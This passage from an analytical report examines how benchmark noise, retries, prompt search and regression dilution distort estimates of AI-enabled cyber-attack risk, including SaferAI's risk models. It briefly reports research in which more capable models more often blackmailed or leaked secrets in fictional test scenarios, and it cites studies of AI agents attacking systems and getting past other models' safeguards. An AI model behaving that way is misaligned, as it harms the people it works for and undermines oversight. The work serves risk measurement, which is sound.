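Shared error matters again when the analyst wants to estimate the level of harm from one model. Someone who looks up a single score on an expert's curve needs to count the full 62.5 units as error. With a fitted line, whether shared error matters depends on which tasks the new model takes. Suppose again that the original 40 tasks were hard enough to lower every score by 6 points. If the new model takes the same 40 tasks, its score is also 6 points too low, which cancels the error in the line. If it takes a new set of typical difficulty, the analyst will overestimate the chance of a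 successful attack by 3 percentage points.

### Retries

So far, a model's luck on a particular run has counted as error. That is right if an attacker gets a single attempt. But consider two invented models that both average 20% on the 40 tasks. The first solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the others. The second has a one-in-five chance on every task. Single runs can't tell them apart, because both have an expected score of 20% and a standard error of 6.3 points. For an attacker who can try ten times and recognize success, the first model still solves 20% of the tasks, while the second solves

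$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

| Model (all invented) | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same fifth of the tasks | 20% | 20% |
| Chances follow Wang's U-shaped curve | 20% | 46% |
| Solves each task a fifth of the time | 20% | 89% |

Averaging ten runs would give about 20% for all three models, with less noise than a single run, but it would measure the wrong quantity. Average scores can even rank models in the wrong order. In Wang's example, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model's average score is five times as high, but if answers can be checked reliably, the first is expected to solve more questions once each model gets at least seven attempts per question.

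Real models tend to fall between the extremes. METR reports that an agent based on GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. An attacker who needed every attempt to work could count on about a third of such tasks, while one with unlimited retries could get close to two thirds.

Whether retries are possible depends on the attack. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish two kinds of environment. In a non-stateful one, the attacker can return to the starting point after a failure, as when analyzing a copy of a program on their own computer. In a stateful one, earlier actions have lasting effects (a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords), so the researchers allow only one attempt. Attackers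 usually know when they have succeeded, because they have gained access or found the hidden information. Extra attempts are worth much less where failures are hard to notice.

To score performance with retries, evaluators often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in $c$ out of $n$ recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

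$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs picked at random from the $n$ all failed. With 3 successes in 12 runs, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@5 is 84%. The evaluator then averages over tasks. Wei and colleagues found that pass@k rose substantially with more attempts on three sets of capture-the-flag tasks, including Cybench, though each additional attempt helped less than the one before.

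Evaluators have no standard number of attempts. Wei and colleagues list three for the original Cybench study, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card. An analyst who combined such scores would add variation between developers that is unrelated to their models.

Retries also change how much a gain in the average score matters. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. For an attacker who gets one attempt, the chance of success doubles from about 30% to 60%, although ten runs per version give only a rough estimate. If the attacker could reset the network and make ten independent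 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 97% with the early version and over 99% with the later one, so the improvement would hardly matter. Wei and colleagues class network attacks as stateful, which makes the one-attempt figures the better guide.

The success chance of a step should include only retries within a single attack. If an attacker fails against one company and moves on to the next, a risk model already includes the new attack in its number of attempts per year, so including it in the success chance too would count it twice.

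A score that allows for retries still contains error. If the evaluator gives the second model in the table ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model's expected score is 89%, with a standard error of about 4.9 points. Its true capability, X, is then the score it would average with ten attempts per task. In the constructed example, the attacker has only one attempt at the step, so run-to-run luck still counts as error and the figure of 31.25 still applies.

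### Searching for a good prompt

Attackers may also try several wordings of a request and keep the best, so their results depend on how well the model does with a good prompt. The average score across prompts then underestimates what they can achieve. Testing more prompts makes that average more precise but doesn't correct the underestimate.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using a model's score with its best prompt for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and its average score across prompts to judge how well it handles varied wording. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two of the models they tested scored 0.74 with the best wording but averaged 0.17 and 0.15. The models were small and date from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models, but evaluators still have to choose between the two measures.

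A determined criminal group resembles the developer, and a novice who types a single request is closer to the average. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the benchmark's own instructions scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, but generally lower than the best paraphrase. A score obtained with those instructions could therefore overstate the performance a novice would get and understate what a criminal group would get.

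Rewording a prompt after a failed attempt can work better than repeating it. Wei and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct repeated attempts at 36 tasks from a high-school hacking competition. After each failure, the same model read the record of the attempt and rewrote the task prompt. This solved more tasks than repeating the original prompt the same number of times. It was also the most effective of the five methods they compared at a compute budget equivalent to eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36. Their largest gains were more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, raising the score to above 80%. Attackers can rarely search like this against a live system that records their failures, but they may be able to practice on a copy first.

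An evaluator who wants the score with a good prompt has to search for one too, and this creates a new error. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Messing gives the expected inflation from picking the best of $K$ configurations as

$$\operatorname{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)] \times \sigma$$

where each $Z$ is a standard normal draw and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For ten configurations the first factor is about 1.54. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the prompts are in fact equally good. With run-to-run noise of 5.6 points, the best prompt will still appear to be 8.6 points better than average. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure the score on another, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) offers a cheaper way to search,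 a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores over more than 100 prompts, including the best one, from a limited number of evaluations.

Prompt search seems to raise some models' scores more than others', so leaving it out could change the slope as well as the intercept. An equal increase for every model would affect only the intercept. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, LLaMA models were competitive with T5 models on a set of simple language tasks when each had its best prompt, but tended to lag behind on average. An analyst who used the average scores would place the LLaMA models too far to the left relative to the others.

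### Whether prompt effects are random error

Treating wording as noise at all is controversial. The usual statistics come from classical test theory, developed for human examinees, in which a score is a true score plus a random error. The error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that current AI systems systematically violate such assumptions. They write a model's result on question $i$ as

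$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the capability on that question and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The other terms are the effects of the phrasing $x_i$, of settings $h$ such as temperature, and of the context $c$, such as the instructions that precede the question. These effects are systematic. A phrasing that confuses a model will probably confuse it again tomorrow, and running the test again doesn't make the effect average out.

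Jo and Wilson add that more questions may not help either. Benchmark authors can vary the questions widely, but each question usually gets one phrasing, and the same people or process produce all the phrasings. If their style happens to suit a model, it will suit the model throughout the benchmark. Evaluators then can't use the data to tell a capable model from one that benefits from the style.

The effect of a wording can be fixed for each prompt and still be random for the evaluation as a whole, because the randomness comes from which prompts are selected. Messing's model relies on this when it treats wordings, like items, as random draws. A question's difficulty is also fixed, yet few people object to treating questions as a random sample. If true capability is defined as the average over some population of prompts, the effects of wording average to zero across that population by definition.

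Jo and Wilson's own remedy is similar. They recommend testing several phrasings of each question, and they assume that the effects of phrasing average zero over the "natural" ways of asking it. It is still disputed whether the prompts in an evaluation fairly represent those natural phrasings. Jo and Wilson call the true distribution of phrasings unknowable and say that no method of generating phrasings can match it. Messing simulated prompts from different distributions, with variances differing by up to a factor of eight, and the predicted errors were still within 2% of the correct values. But unequal variances are a fairly mild problem. If every test prompt were less effective than the ones attackers write, the scores would all be too low, and the spread between prompts would not reveal this.

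Jo and Wilson's objection seems right for a benchmark with a single house style. An evaluator with only one wording can't estimate how much error that wording adds. Treating wording as random is reasonable when there are several independently written prompts and the goal is to estimate the average score across them. Even then, the average is not an adequate measure when the harm comes from attackers who search for the best prompt. Their advantage over the average is part of the capability, and the evaluator has to measure it separately for each model.

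## Classical error and the weakened slope

The scores of the twelve invented models contain error that differs from one model to the next, with a variance of 31.25. This error flattens the line the analyst fits through the scores. The true slope is 0.5, but on average the analyst will find 0.38, or 0.17 when fitting the frontier models alone. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution or attenuation.

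### The classical error model

With classical error, a model's score is its true capability plus a random amount:

$$W = X + U$$

Here $U$ is the error specific to each model. The analyst can leave out error that all the models share, because it moves the line sideways without changing its slope.

The error must be unrelated to true capability, so that strong models are no more likely than weak ones to score too high. Among models of equal capability, it must also be unrelated to the harm parameter, so that a model whose score is too high is no more useful to an attacker than one whose score is too low.

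Suppose that the harm parameter follows a straight line, $Y = \alpha + \beta X + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ is the true slope and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects $Y$ and is unrelated to $X$. The fitted slope is the covariance of $W$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $W$. For the covariance, substitute the two equations and multiply out:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W,Y) = \beta\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Cov}(X,\varepsilon) + \beta\operatorname{Cov}(U,X) + \operatorname{Cov}(U,\varepsilon) = \beta\operatorname{Var}(X)$$

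The last three terms in the middle are zero under the assumptions, so the error has no effect on the covariance. It does add to the variance of the scores:

$$\operatorname{Var}(W) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(U)$$

As the number of models grows, the fitted slope therefore tends to

$$b \to \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(U)} = \lambda\beta$$

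The fraction λ is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models. It lies between 0 and 1, so classical error in a single predictor shrinks the slope towards zero but can't reverse its sign. For the twelve models,

$$\lambda = \frac{100}{100+31.25} \approx 0.76 \qquad\qquad \lambda\beta \approx 0.76 \times 0.5 \approx 0.38$$

In the earlier risk model, a 10-point gain in capability raises the chance of the attack step from 25% to 30%. With a slope of 0.38, the analyst would estimate 28.8% and miss about a quarter of the increase in expected harm.

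If the error is larger for some models than for others, $\operatorname{Var}(U)$ is the average of their error variances, and the result still holds. These differences can be very large in practice. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the capability of 782 models from public benchmark scores, and the standard errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described how measurement error weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. Epidemiologists later had the same problem when they used one reading of a patient's blood pressure in place of its long-term average. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) gives an example from a maternity clinic. With one reading per woman, each additional 10 mmHg of blood pressure was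 associated with 1.18 μmol/L more creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Repeated readings showed that a single reading had a reliability of 0.6. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 2.04 μmol/L, with a wide 95% interval of 0.22 to 4.23.

### Why noise in the outcome is different

An example with four invented models shows why noise in the score biases the slope while noise in the outcome doesn't. The true slope is again 0.5.

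| Invented model | True capability | Noisy score | Exact outcome | Noisy outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 30 | 35 |

When capability and the outcome are both measured exactly, the outcome rises by 10 points over 20 points of capability, a slope of 0.5. When the noisy score replaces true capability, the lowest and highest scores are 40 points apart, although the models with those scores differ by only 20 points in true capability. The same 10-point rise in the outcome is now spread over 40 points, so the fitted slope falls to 0.25.

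Noise in the outcome moves the points up and down instead. At each level of capability, one model moves up by 5 and another moves down by 5, so the fitted line keeps its slope of 0.5. If both the score and the outcome are noisy, the slope is 0.25, the same as with a noisy score alone. Outcome noise doesn't bias the slope, but it does make it less certain, because the ups and downs rarely cancel exactly in a small sample.

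Correlations behave differently. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, so noise in either variable weakens it. Spearman's formula is

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\lambda_W \lambda_Y}$$

where $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_Y$ are the reliabilities of the score and the outcome. Many studies of AI safety report correlations and not slopes, so noise in their outcomes matters too.

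### Why more models do not help

More data brings the estimate closer to $\lambda\beta$ rather than to the true slope $\beta$. If capability and error are normally distributed and outcomes are exact, twelve models would typically give a 95% confidence interval for the slope from about 0.22 to 0.54, which includes the true slope of 0.5. With 1,200 models, the interval would shrink to about 0.37 to 0.39, and the analyst would confidently rule out the true slope.

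Testing whether any link exists is safer. If the true slope is zero, so is $\lambda\beta$, and noise alone does not create a link. Bennett, Landry and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, note that the usual significance test stays valid with one mismeasured predictor but loses power, so it misses more real links. They add that neither conclusion carries over to a regression with several noisy predictors, where the bias can go in any direction. Vaccaro and colleagues propose this kind of regression, with several benchmarks predicting uplift at once.

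### Why a narrow range of capability makes dilution severe

Reliability depends on the models as well as the test. The frontier models take the same 40 tasks with the same error variance of 31.25, but the standard deviation of their true capability is only 4 points, a variance of 16. Their reliability ratio is

$$\lambda = \frac{16}{16+31.25} \approx 0.34$$

The true slope is 0.5 in both groups, but about two thirds of the variance in the frontier models' scores is noise, so their estimated slope is only 0.17. An analyst who fitted both groups might wrongly conclude that extra capability matters less at the frontier, because the line there is less than half as steep.

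Measurement error also makes the link hard to detect. In the example, true capability fully determines $Y$, but the correlation between score and outcome among the frontier models is only $\sqrt{0.34}$, or 0.58. An analyst with ten such models needs a correlation of about 0.63 for significance at the 5% level, and so would miss the relationship more than half the time.

Real tests can look very reliable because researchers tried them on a wide variety of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 45 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and estimated a reliability of 0.97 by comparing scores on random halves of the test. The scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the error variance was roughly 10. If true capability had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same error would reduce the reliability to about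 0.6. Even that may be too high, because each model was tested only once and the estimate leaves out any error that affects a whole run.

Risk analysts often care most about the newest models, whose capabilities are likely to span a narrow range. Adding older and weaker models widens the range, but this helps only if harm depends on capability in the same way for them. The other remedy is a less noisy test. Suppose four fifths of the error variance in the example (25 units) comes from random variation between runs, and the other 6.25 units come from tasks that happen to suit some models better than others. Averaging five runs divides the first part by five and leaves the second unchanged, for a total of 5 + 6.25 = 11.25. With the same 200 attempts per model, the evaluator could instead run each model once on 200 different tasks, which divides both parts by five, for a total of 5 + 1.25 =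 6.25.

| Test (all invented) | Error variance | λ, all twelve | Slope, all twelve | λ, frontier | Slope, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one run | 31.25 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 40 tasks, five runs | 11.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 200 tasks, one run | 6.25 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Five runs remove more than half of the bias for the whole group, but the slope for the frontier models is still well below 0.5. More runs on the same 40 tasks could not raise it above 0.36.

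### When the diluted line is still right

For some purposes the diluted line gives the correct answer, and the true slope would give a wrong one. Suppose a new model comes from the same population as the twelve, takes the same test once and scores 65%, which is 15 points above average. Models that score this high are lucky more often than unlucky. If capability and error are normally distributed, their average true capability is

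$$50 + 0.76 \times 15 \approx 61.4$$

The true slope predicts an increase of 5.7 percentage points in $Y$ from 11.4 points of capability. The diluted slope gives the same answer directly from the raw score, $0.38 \times 15 \approx 5.7$, because it already includes the right discount for luck. Applying the true slope to the raw score would predict an increase of 7.5 percentage points, which is too high for an average model with that score.

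That discount is right only for models from the same population, tested with the same amount of noise. If a later-generation model's true capability is 30 points above the old average, its score will also be about 30 points above that average, because luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

$$\text{diluted line: } 0.38 \times 30 \approx 11.4 \qquad\qquad \text{true line: } 0.5 \times 30 = 15$$

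The analyst would estimate the chance of the attack step at 36.4% instead of the true 40%, and the expected harm at $14.6 million a year instead of $16 million. The shortfall is larger for models further above the old average. If the analyst fitted the line to the frontier models alone, a new model 30 points above their average would appear to raise the chance by only 5.1 percentage points.

A better test causes a similar problem. If the new model comes from the original population but its score is an average of five runs, luck accounts for less of a high score, and the correct slope is 0.45. The old line was fitted to single-run scores, so for a score 15 points above average it would predict an increase of 5.7 percentage points instead of the correct 6.7. An evaluator who improves a benchmark therefore can't keep using a line fitted to the older, noisier scores.

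Vaccaro and colleagues propose uplift forecasts with "a new minor model version" in mind. Such a version may be similar enough to the existing models for an uncorrected line to work, at least if testers use the same benchmarks in the same way. But an uncorrected line predicts too little uplift for a large advance, which is the kind most likely to cross their threshold for new human experiments. They do not discuss error in the benchmark scores when they set out the proposal.

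### Published regressions of harm on capability

Few researchers have published anything like the regression that risk analysts want. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) perhaps comes closest. It relates how often one model gets past another's safeguards to the gap between their scores on a general knowledge test. Other studies report correlations between safety and capability, and Spearman's formula gives a rough estimate of how much measurement error could have weakened those correlations.

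In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 31 models gave advice on 100 medical cases, and specialists' ratings determined how harmful each recommendation or omission was. The researchers ran each model ten times with two prompts, which reduces noise in the outcome. The safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks do not easily predict clinical safety, because most of the variance remained unexplained.

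A correlation of 0.61 means that GPQA-Diamond scores account for 37% of the variance in safety scores. If the safety scores were exact, true capability would account for more than half of the variance only if the reliability of GPQA-Diamond were below about 0.74. Its reliability was 0.97 among the models that Wang and colleagues tested, so noise in the benchmark scores probably doesn't explain why the share is below half, unless the 31 medical models were much closer together in capability than those models.

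Wang and colleagues correlated capability, measured by combining GPQA-Diamond with MMLU, with several safety measures. One of these was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse in these scenarios (a rank correlation of −0.44). They report this correlation without correcting it for measurement error, but warn, when discussing their adjusted results, that error in the capability tests can weaken such associations. The capability tests had reliabilities of 0.96 or 0.97, so their error would have shrunk the correlation by only about 2%. The safety measure's two scenarios agreed only moderately, and its estimated reliability of 0.70 would by itself shrink a correlation by about 16%.

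The choice of models mattered more than either. When Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but there was not enough data to tell whether the change was real. With so few models, an analyst could correct carefully for noise in the scores and still not know how strong the link is.

Error in the predictor could also have affected the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which used computing power instead of a test score. Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned uniformly, persuasion rose by 1.83 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, compared with 0.32 among models that developers had fine-tuned. Regression dilution alone could turn 1.83 into 0.32 only if error made up more than four fifths of the variance in the computing power estimates for the developer-tuned models. Those estimates would then typically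 be wrong by a factor of about seven. That much error seems unlikely, so the researchers' own explanation, differences in fine-tuning, is more convincing.

Risk models that rely on experts have a related weakness. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume accurate evaluations. They worry mainly about tests that fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, which would make every risk estimate too low.

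Studies that try to account for error in capability scores are easier to find when the outcome is something other than harm. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) redraws each model's capability index 100 times from its estimated error and checks whether the results change. This can show that a result is fragile, but it can't recover the slope that error-free scores would give, because each redraw adds new error to an index that already contains some.

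Zhu's study of AI prices shows how much such noise can matter. Zhu regressed the prices of AI models on their estimated capability to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. One version of the analysis replaced each capability estimate with random draws from the range consistent with the benchmark scores. The draws did not depend on prices, so they added noise to the predictor, and the slope fell to 0.61 times its value with the original estimates. The estimated price decline fell with it, from about 59% to about 40% a year.

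A standard correction for classical error should make a diluted slope steeper, but in Zhu's data it also produced a flatter slope than the original estimates. This may be partly because it pulled the models with the least certain scores towards the average for models released at the same time, instead of shrinking all the scores equally. The corrected estimate was a price decline of about 53% a year. Zhu could not establish which of the three treatments was correct and reported the decline under each.

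## Berkson error and expert estimates tied to a score

Some errors in a capability score, called Berkson errors after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, do not flatten the slope. They occur when true capability varies around a fixed score, whereas in the constructed example the score varies around a fixed true capability. Suppose a company publishes one benchmark score for a model, and thousands of customers then run the model with their own prompts and software. A researcher studying those customers would give them all the same score, although the model is more capable in some setups than in others.

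### Why the slope stays unbiased

With Berkson error, true capability is the assigned score plus a random amount:

$$X = W + U$$

where $U$ averages zero and is independent of $W$. This looks like a rearrangement of the classical equation, $W = X + U$, but the assumption about independence has changed. Classical error is unrelated to true capability, so high scores tend to be lucky ones. Berkson error is unrelated to the score, so a high score is no more likely to be an overestimate than a low one.

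To see the effect on the slope, substitute the equation into the straight line for harm:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X + \varepsilon = \alpha + \beta W + (\beta U + \varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is also unrelated to the score, everything in the brackets behaves like noise in the outcome, which does not bias a slope. The covariance confirms this:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(W,Y) = \beta\operatorname{Var}(W) + \beta\operatorname{Cov}(W,U) + \operatorname{Cov}(W,\varepsilon) = \beta\operatorname{Var}(W)$$

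Dividing by the variance of $W$ gives the true slope, $\beta$. The points do scatter more widely around the line, because the variance around it is now

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(U)$$

Four invented deployments, again with a true slope of 0.5, show both results.

| Invented deployment | Assigned score | True capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 15 |
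| B | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 35 |

The average outcome is 20 at a score of 40 and 30 at a score of 60, so the fitted slope is 0.5. Each outcome lies 5 points above or below the line, so the variance around the line is 25, which equals $0.5^2$ times the error variance of 100. This extra scatter makes the slope less certain in a small sample. Unlike with classical error, though, more data will bring the estimate closer to the true slope.

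When two variables both contain error, an analyst can fit a line that predicts the second from the first or the first from the second, and the two lines differ. Berkson discussed this problem in a 1950 article, "Are There Two Regressions?" He pointed out that in many experiments the researcher chooses a target value, such as a dose of 10 milligrams, and the dose actually given varies a little around it. An ordinary regression of the outcome on the target dose then has the right slope, despite the error in the doses.

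Occupational health studies have the same error structure, though they are not experiments. Researchers can rarely find out how much of a hazard each worker encountered decades ago, so they use a job exposure matrix, a table of the average exposure in each occupation, and give every worker the average for their job. Two electricians get the same number even if one of them spent years next to a transformer. Using the average does not bias a linear regression, though it can bias a non-linear one. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, studied a job exposure matrix for magnetic fields, using data from a seven-country study of brain cancer.

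The number in the table has to be the right kind of average. In simulations by Oraby and colleagues, the arithmetic mean worked best when exposures within a job followed a gamma distribution, while their previous study supported the geometric mean for log-normal exposures. For a linear harm model, the assigned score has to equal the arithmetic mean of the capabilities it represents.

### Telling the two types apart

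If repeating the test on the same model would change the score, the error is classical, because the score varies around a fixed true capability. If many cases have the same score but differ in true capability, it is Berkson error, because true capability varies around a fixed score.

| Predictor | What comes first | What varies around it | Main type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own test score | The model's capability | The score, from test to test | Classical |
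| Average exposure for a job | The job's average | Each worker's exposure | Berkson |
| One published score for all deployments | The published score | Capability in each deployment | Berkson, plus classical error in the score |
| Capability predicted from an index or model family | The prediction | Each model's capability | Berkson, if the prediction is unbiased |

The last row applies when nobody has tested a model and an analyst predicts its capability from other information, such as the computing power used to train it. In a least-squares regression, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, as the Berkson argument requires. The same may be true of careful guesses. If the outside estimates of computing power in the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues were best guesses from public information, the true values would scatter around them, and the error would not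 have flattened the slope.

Assigning one score to several systems does not guarantee Berkson error. Epoch AI points out that the name Claude Mythos Preview covers both an early internal version and a much stronger version from April 2026, and that some benchmark results come from the early one. An analyst who assigns those results to the April version will underestimate it every time, so the error does not average to zero and the Berkson result does not apply.

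Many scores contain both types of error. A published score comes from a noisy test, and the deployments then vary around the model's average capability. Let $L$ be that average. Then

$$W = L + U_C \qquad\qquad X = L + U_B$$

where $U_C$ is the classical error in the test and $U_B$ is the deviation of a particular deployment. If the two errors are unrelated to $L$ and to each other, the fitted slope tends to

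$$b \to \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(L)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)+\operatorname{Var}(U_C)}$$

Only the classical part of the error flattens the slope. Suppose each of the twelve invented models has 100 deployments, whose capabilities have a standard deviation of 6 points around the model's average. The slope is 0.38, the same as if all deployments were identical. The differences between deployments add $0.5^2 \times 36 = 9$ to the variance around the line, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The analyst has 1,200 data points but only twelve test scores, and every deployment of a model has the same test error.

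Job exposure tables are also mixtures. Researchers compiled the brain cancer study's table from several sets of measurements, and an entry based on only a few workers may be some way from the true average for the job.

### The SaferAI cyber risk models

Risk models that rely on experts start from a level of benchmark performance and estimate how much harm goes with it. In December 2025, SaferAI, the organization behind the Cybench pilot, published a much larger set of these models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine scenarios, which range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a nation-state that steals missile designs and include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of electricity networks. Each model multiplies the four kinds of factors in the expected-harm formula and takes its attack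 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker goals such as gaining initial access or spreading to other machines.

SaferAI chose two of 24 cyber benchmarks as indicators. One was Cybench, which measures each task's difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. The other was *BountyBench* (2025), which has 25 real software systems and 40 flaws that earned their finders between $10 and $30,485. An agent may have to detect, exploit or patch a flaw, but SaferAI used only the detection tasks. These have no natural order of difficulty, so a language model ranked them in four ways and SaferAI combined the rankings.

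The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. The study covered one scenario, a small criminal group's ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The scenario had ten factors, with five benchmark tasks per factor, so each expert had to consider 50 combinations of factor and task in each of two rounds. For every combination, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

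For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five fictional experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both methods, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two methods' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

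The team combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. The root of the network is the agent's benchmark level, defined as the hardest task it can complete in a single-sample test. To get the total risk, a simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values, then repeats this many times. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

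An analyst can represent uncertainty about a score in the network by spreading probability over several benchmark levels. The report mentions this option, but the published results put 100% on a single task for each benchmark. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that the randomness in the simulation represents uncertainty about the parameters, not variation in outcomes from run to run. The ranges around the published risk estimates therefore reflect the experts' uncertainty but not noise in the test.

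An error in the benchmark level also affects many factors at once, usually in the same direction. If it made five factors 5% too high, for example, their product would be 28% too high. If an expert instead overestimates one factor and underestimates another, the errors partly cancel when the simulation multiplies the factors.

### From a benchmark score to a level in the network

An evaluator reports a percentage, while the network needs a single hardest task. For BountyBench, the team used the best agent it knew of, OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3 model, which had solved five detection tasks, or 12.5%. In the difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added the ranks to get 113 and then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that:

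$$1 + 2 + \dots + 14 = 105 \qquad\qquad 1 + 2 + \dots + 15 = 120$$

The agent therefore entered the network at task 14. The rule makes sense for a model that solves every task up to some point and none beyond it, since the sum of the ranks then gives exactly that point. For an agent with scattered successes, the rule is a compromise. The experts had to assume that this agent could solve all of the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them and had also solved a task as hard as number 41.

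With so few successes, a single one can decide the result. If the agent had failed task 41, the sum would be 72 and the level would fall to 11. The AI-estimated models have values for only ten of the tasks, including tasks 3 and 14 but none in between, so the agent would then have entered at task 3. The success on task 41 could have been luck, because the agent had up to three attempts per task, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge makes their figure slightly too high.

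The version with human experts has only five levels. The report places the agent at the task involving a flaw in a program called LibreChat, but that task is ranked 13th in the text and 16th in a table. If the table is right, the task is above the agent's level, and the rule places the agent at task 3 instead.

For Cybench, the team started from Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on 37 tasks, or about 20 solved. Counting the five untested tasks as failures lowered the score to 48%, which corresponds to the 20th of 42 tasks in order of difficulty. Two other methods, based on the model's results for easy and medium tasks, led to nearly the same level in the network, partly because of rounding. The human experts gave estimates only for tasks 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, so every level from 11 to 23 counts as 11. Within that range, noise in the score doesn't change the estimated risk, but a model just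 below task 24 could move up a whole level by solving one more task.

Both scores are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a 100% success rate on 35 Cybench tasks, with ten attempts at each. SaferAI's "saturated" setting, hypothetical in 2025, therefore now describes existing models on Cybench. The 12.5% on BountyBench is from 2025, and Murray and colleagues already considered it an underestimate of the best AI because the leaderboard had no newer models. Results are generally scarce. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* database covers ten agents and has outcomes for only 28% of the possible agent-task pairs.

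### Why the hardest task solved is biased upwards

The network's definition of capability would cause a larger error if analysts applied it literally and entered the hardest task that a model had solved. Suppose an invented model reliably solves the 20 easiest of 40 tasks. It has a 10% chance of solving each of the next eight and no chance of solving the rest. In a single run, the chance that it solves at least one of those eight is

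$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

The hardest task solved is therefore beyond the model's reliable level more often than not, and has a 34% chance of being one of the four hardest of the eight. The percentage score is much less misleading, because the eight tasks add only 0.8 successes on average, raising the expected score from 50% to 52%.

Extra attempts increase this bias. With three attempts at each of the eight tasks, the chance of at least one success rises to 92%. Errors in the other direction are rare, because they require the model to fail a task it nearly always solves. The error is therefore neither classical nor Berkson, since both of those have a mean of zero. It can change a slope as well as an intercept, because a model near the top of the benchmark has few harder tasks left to solve by luck.

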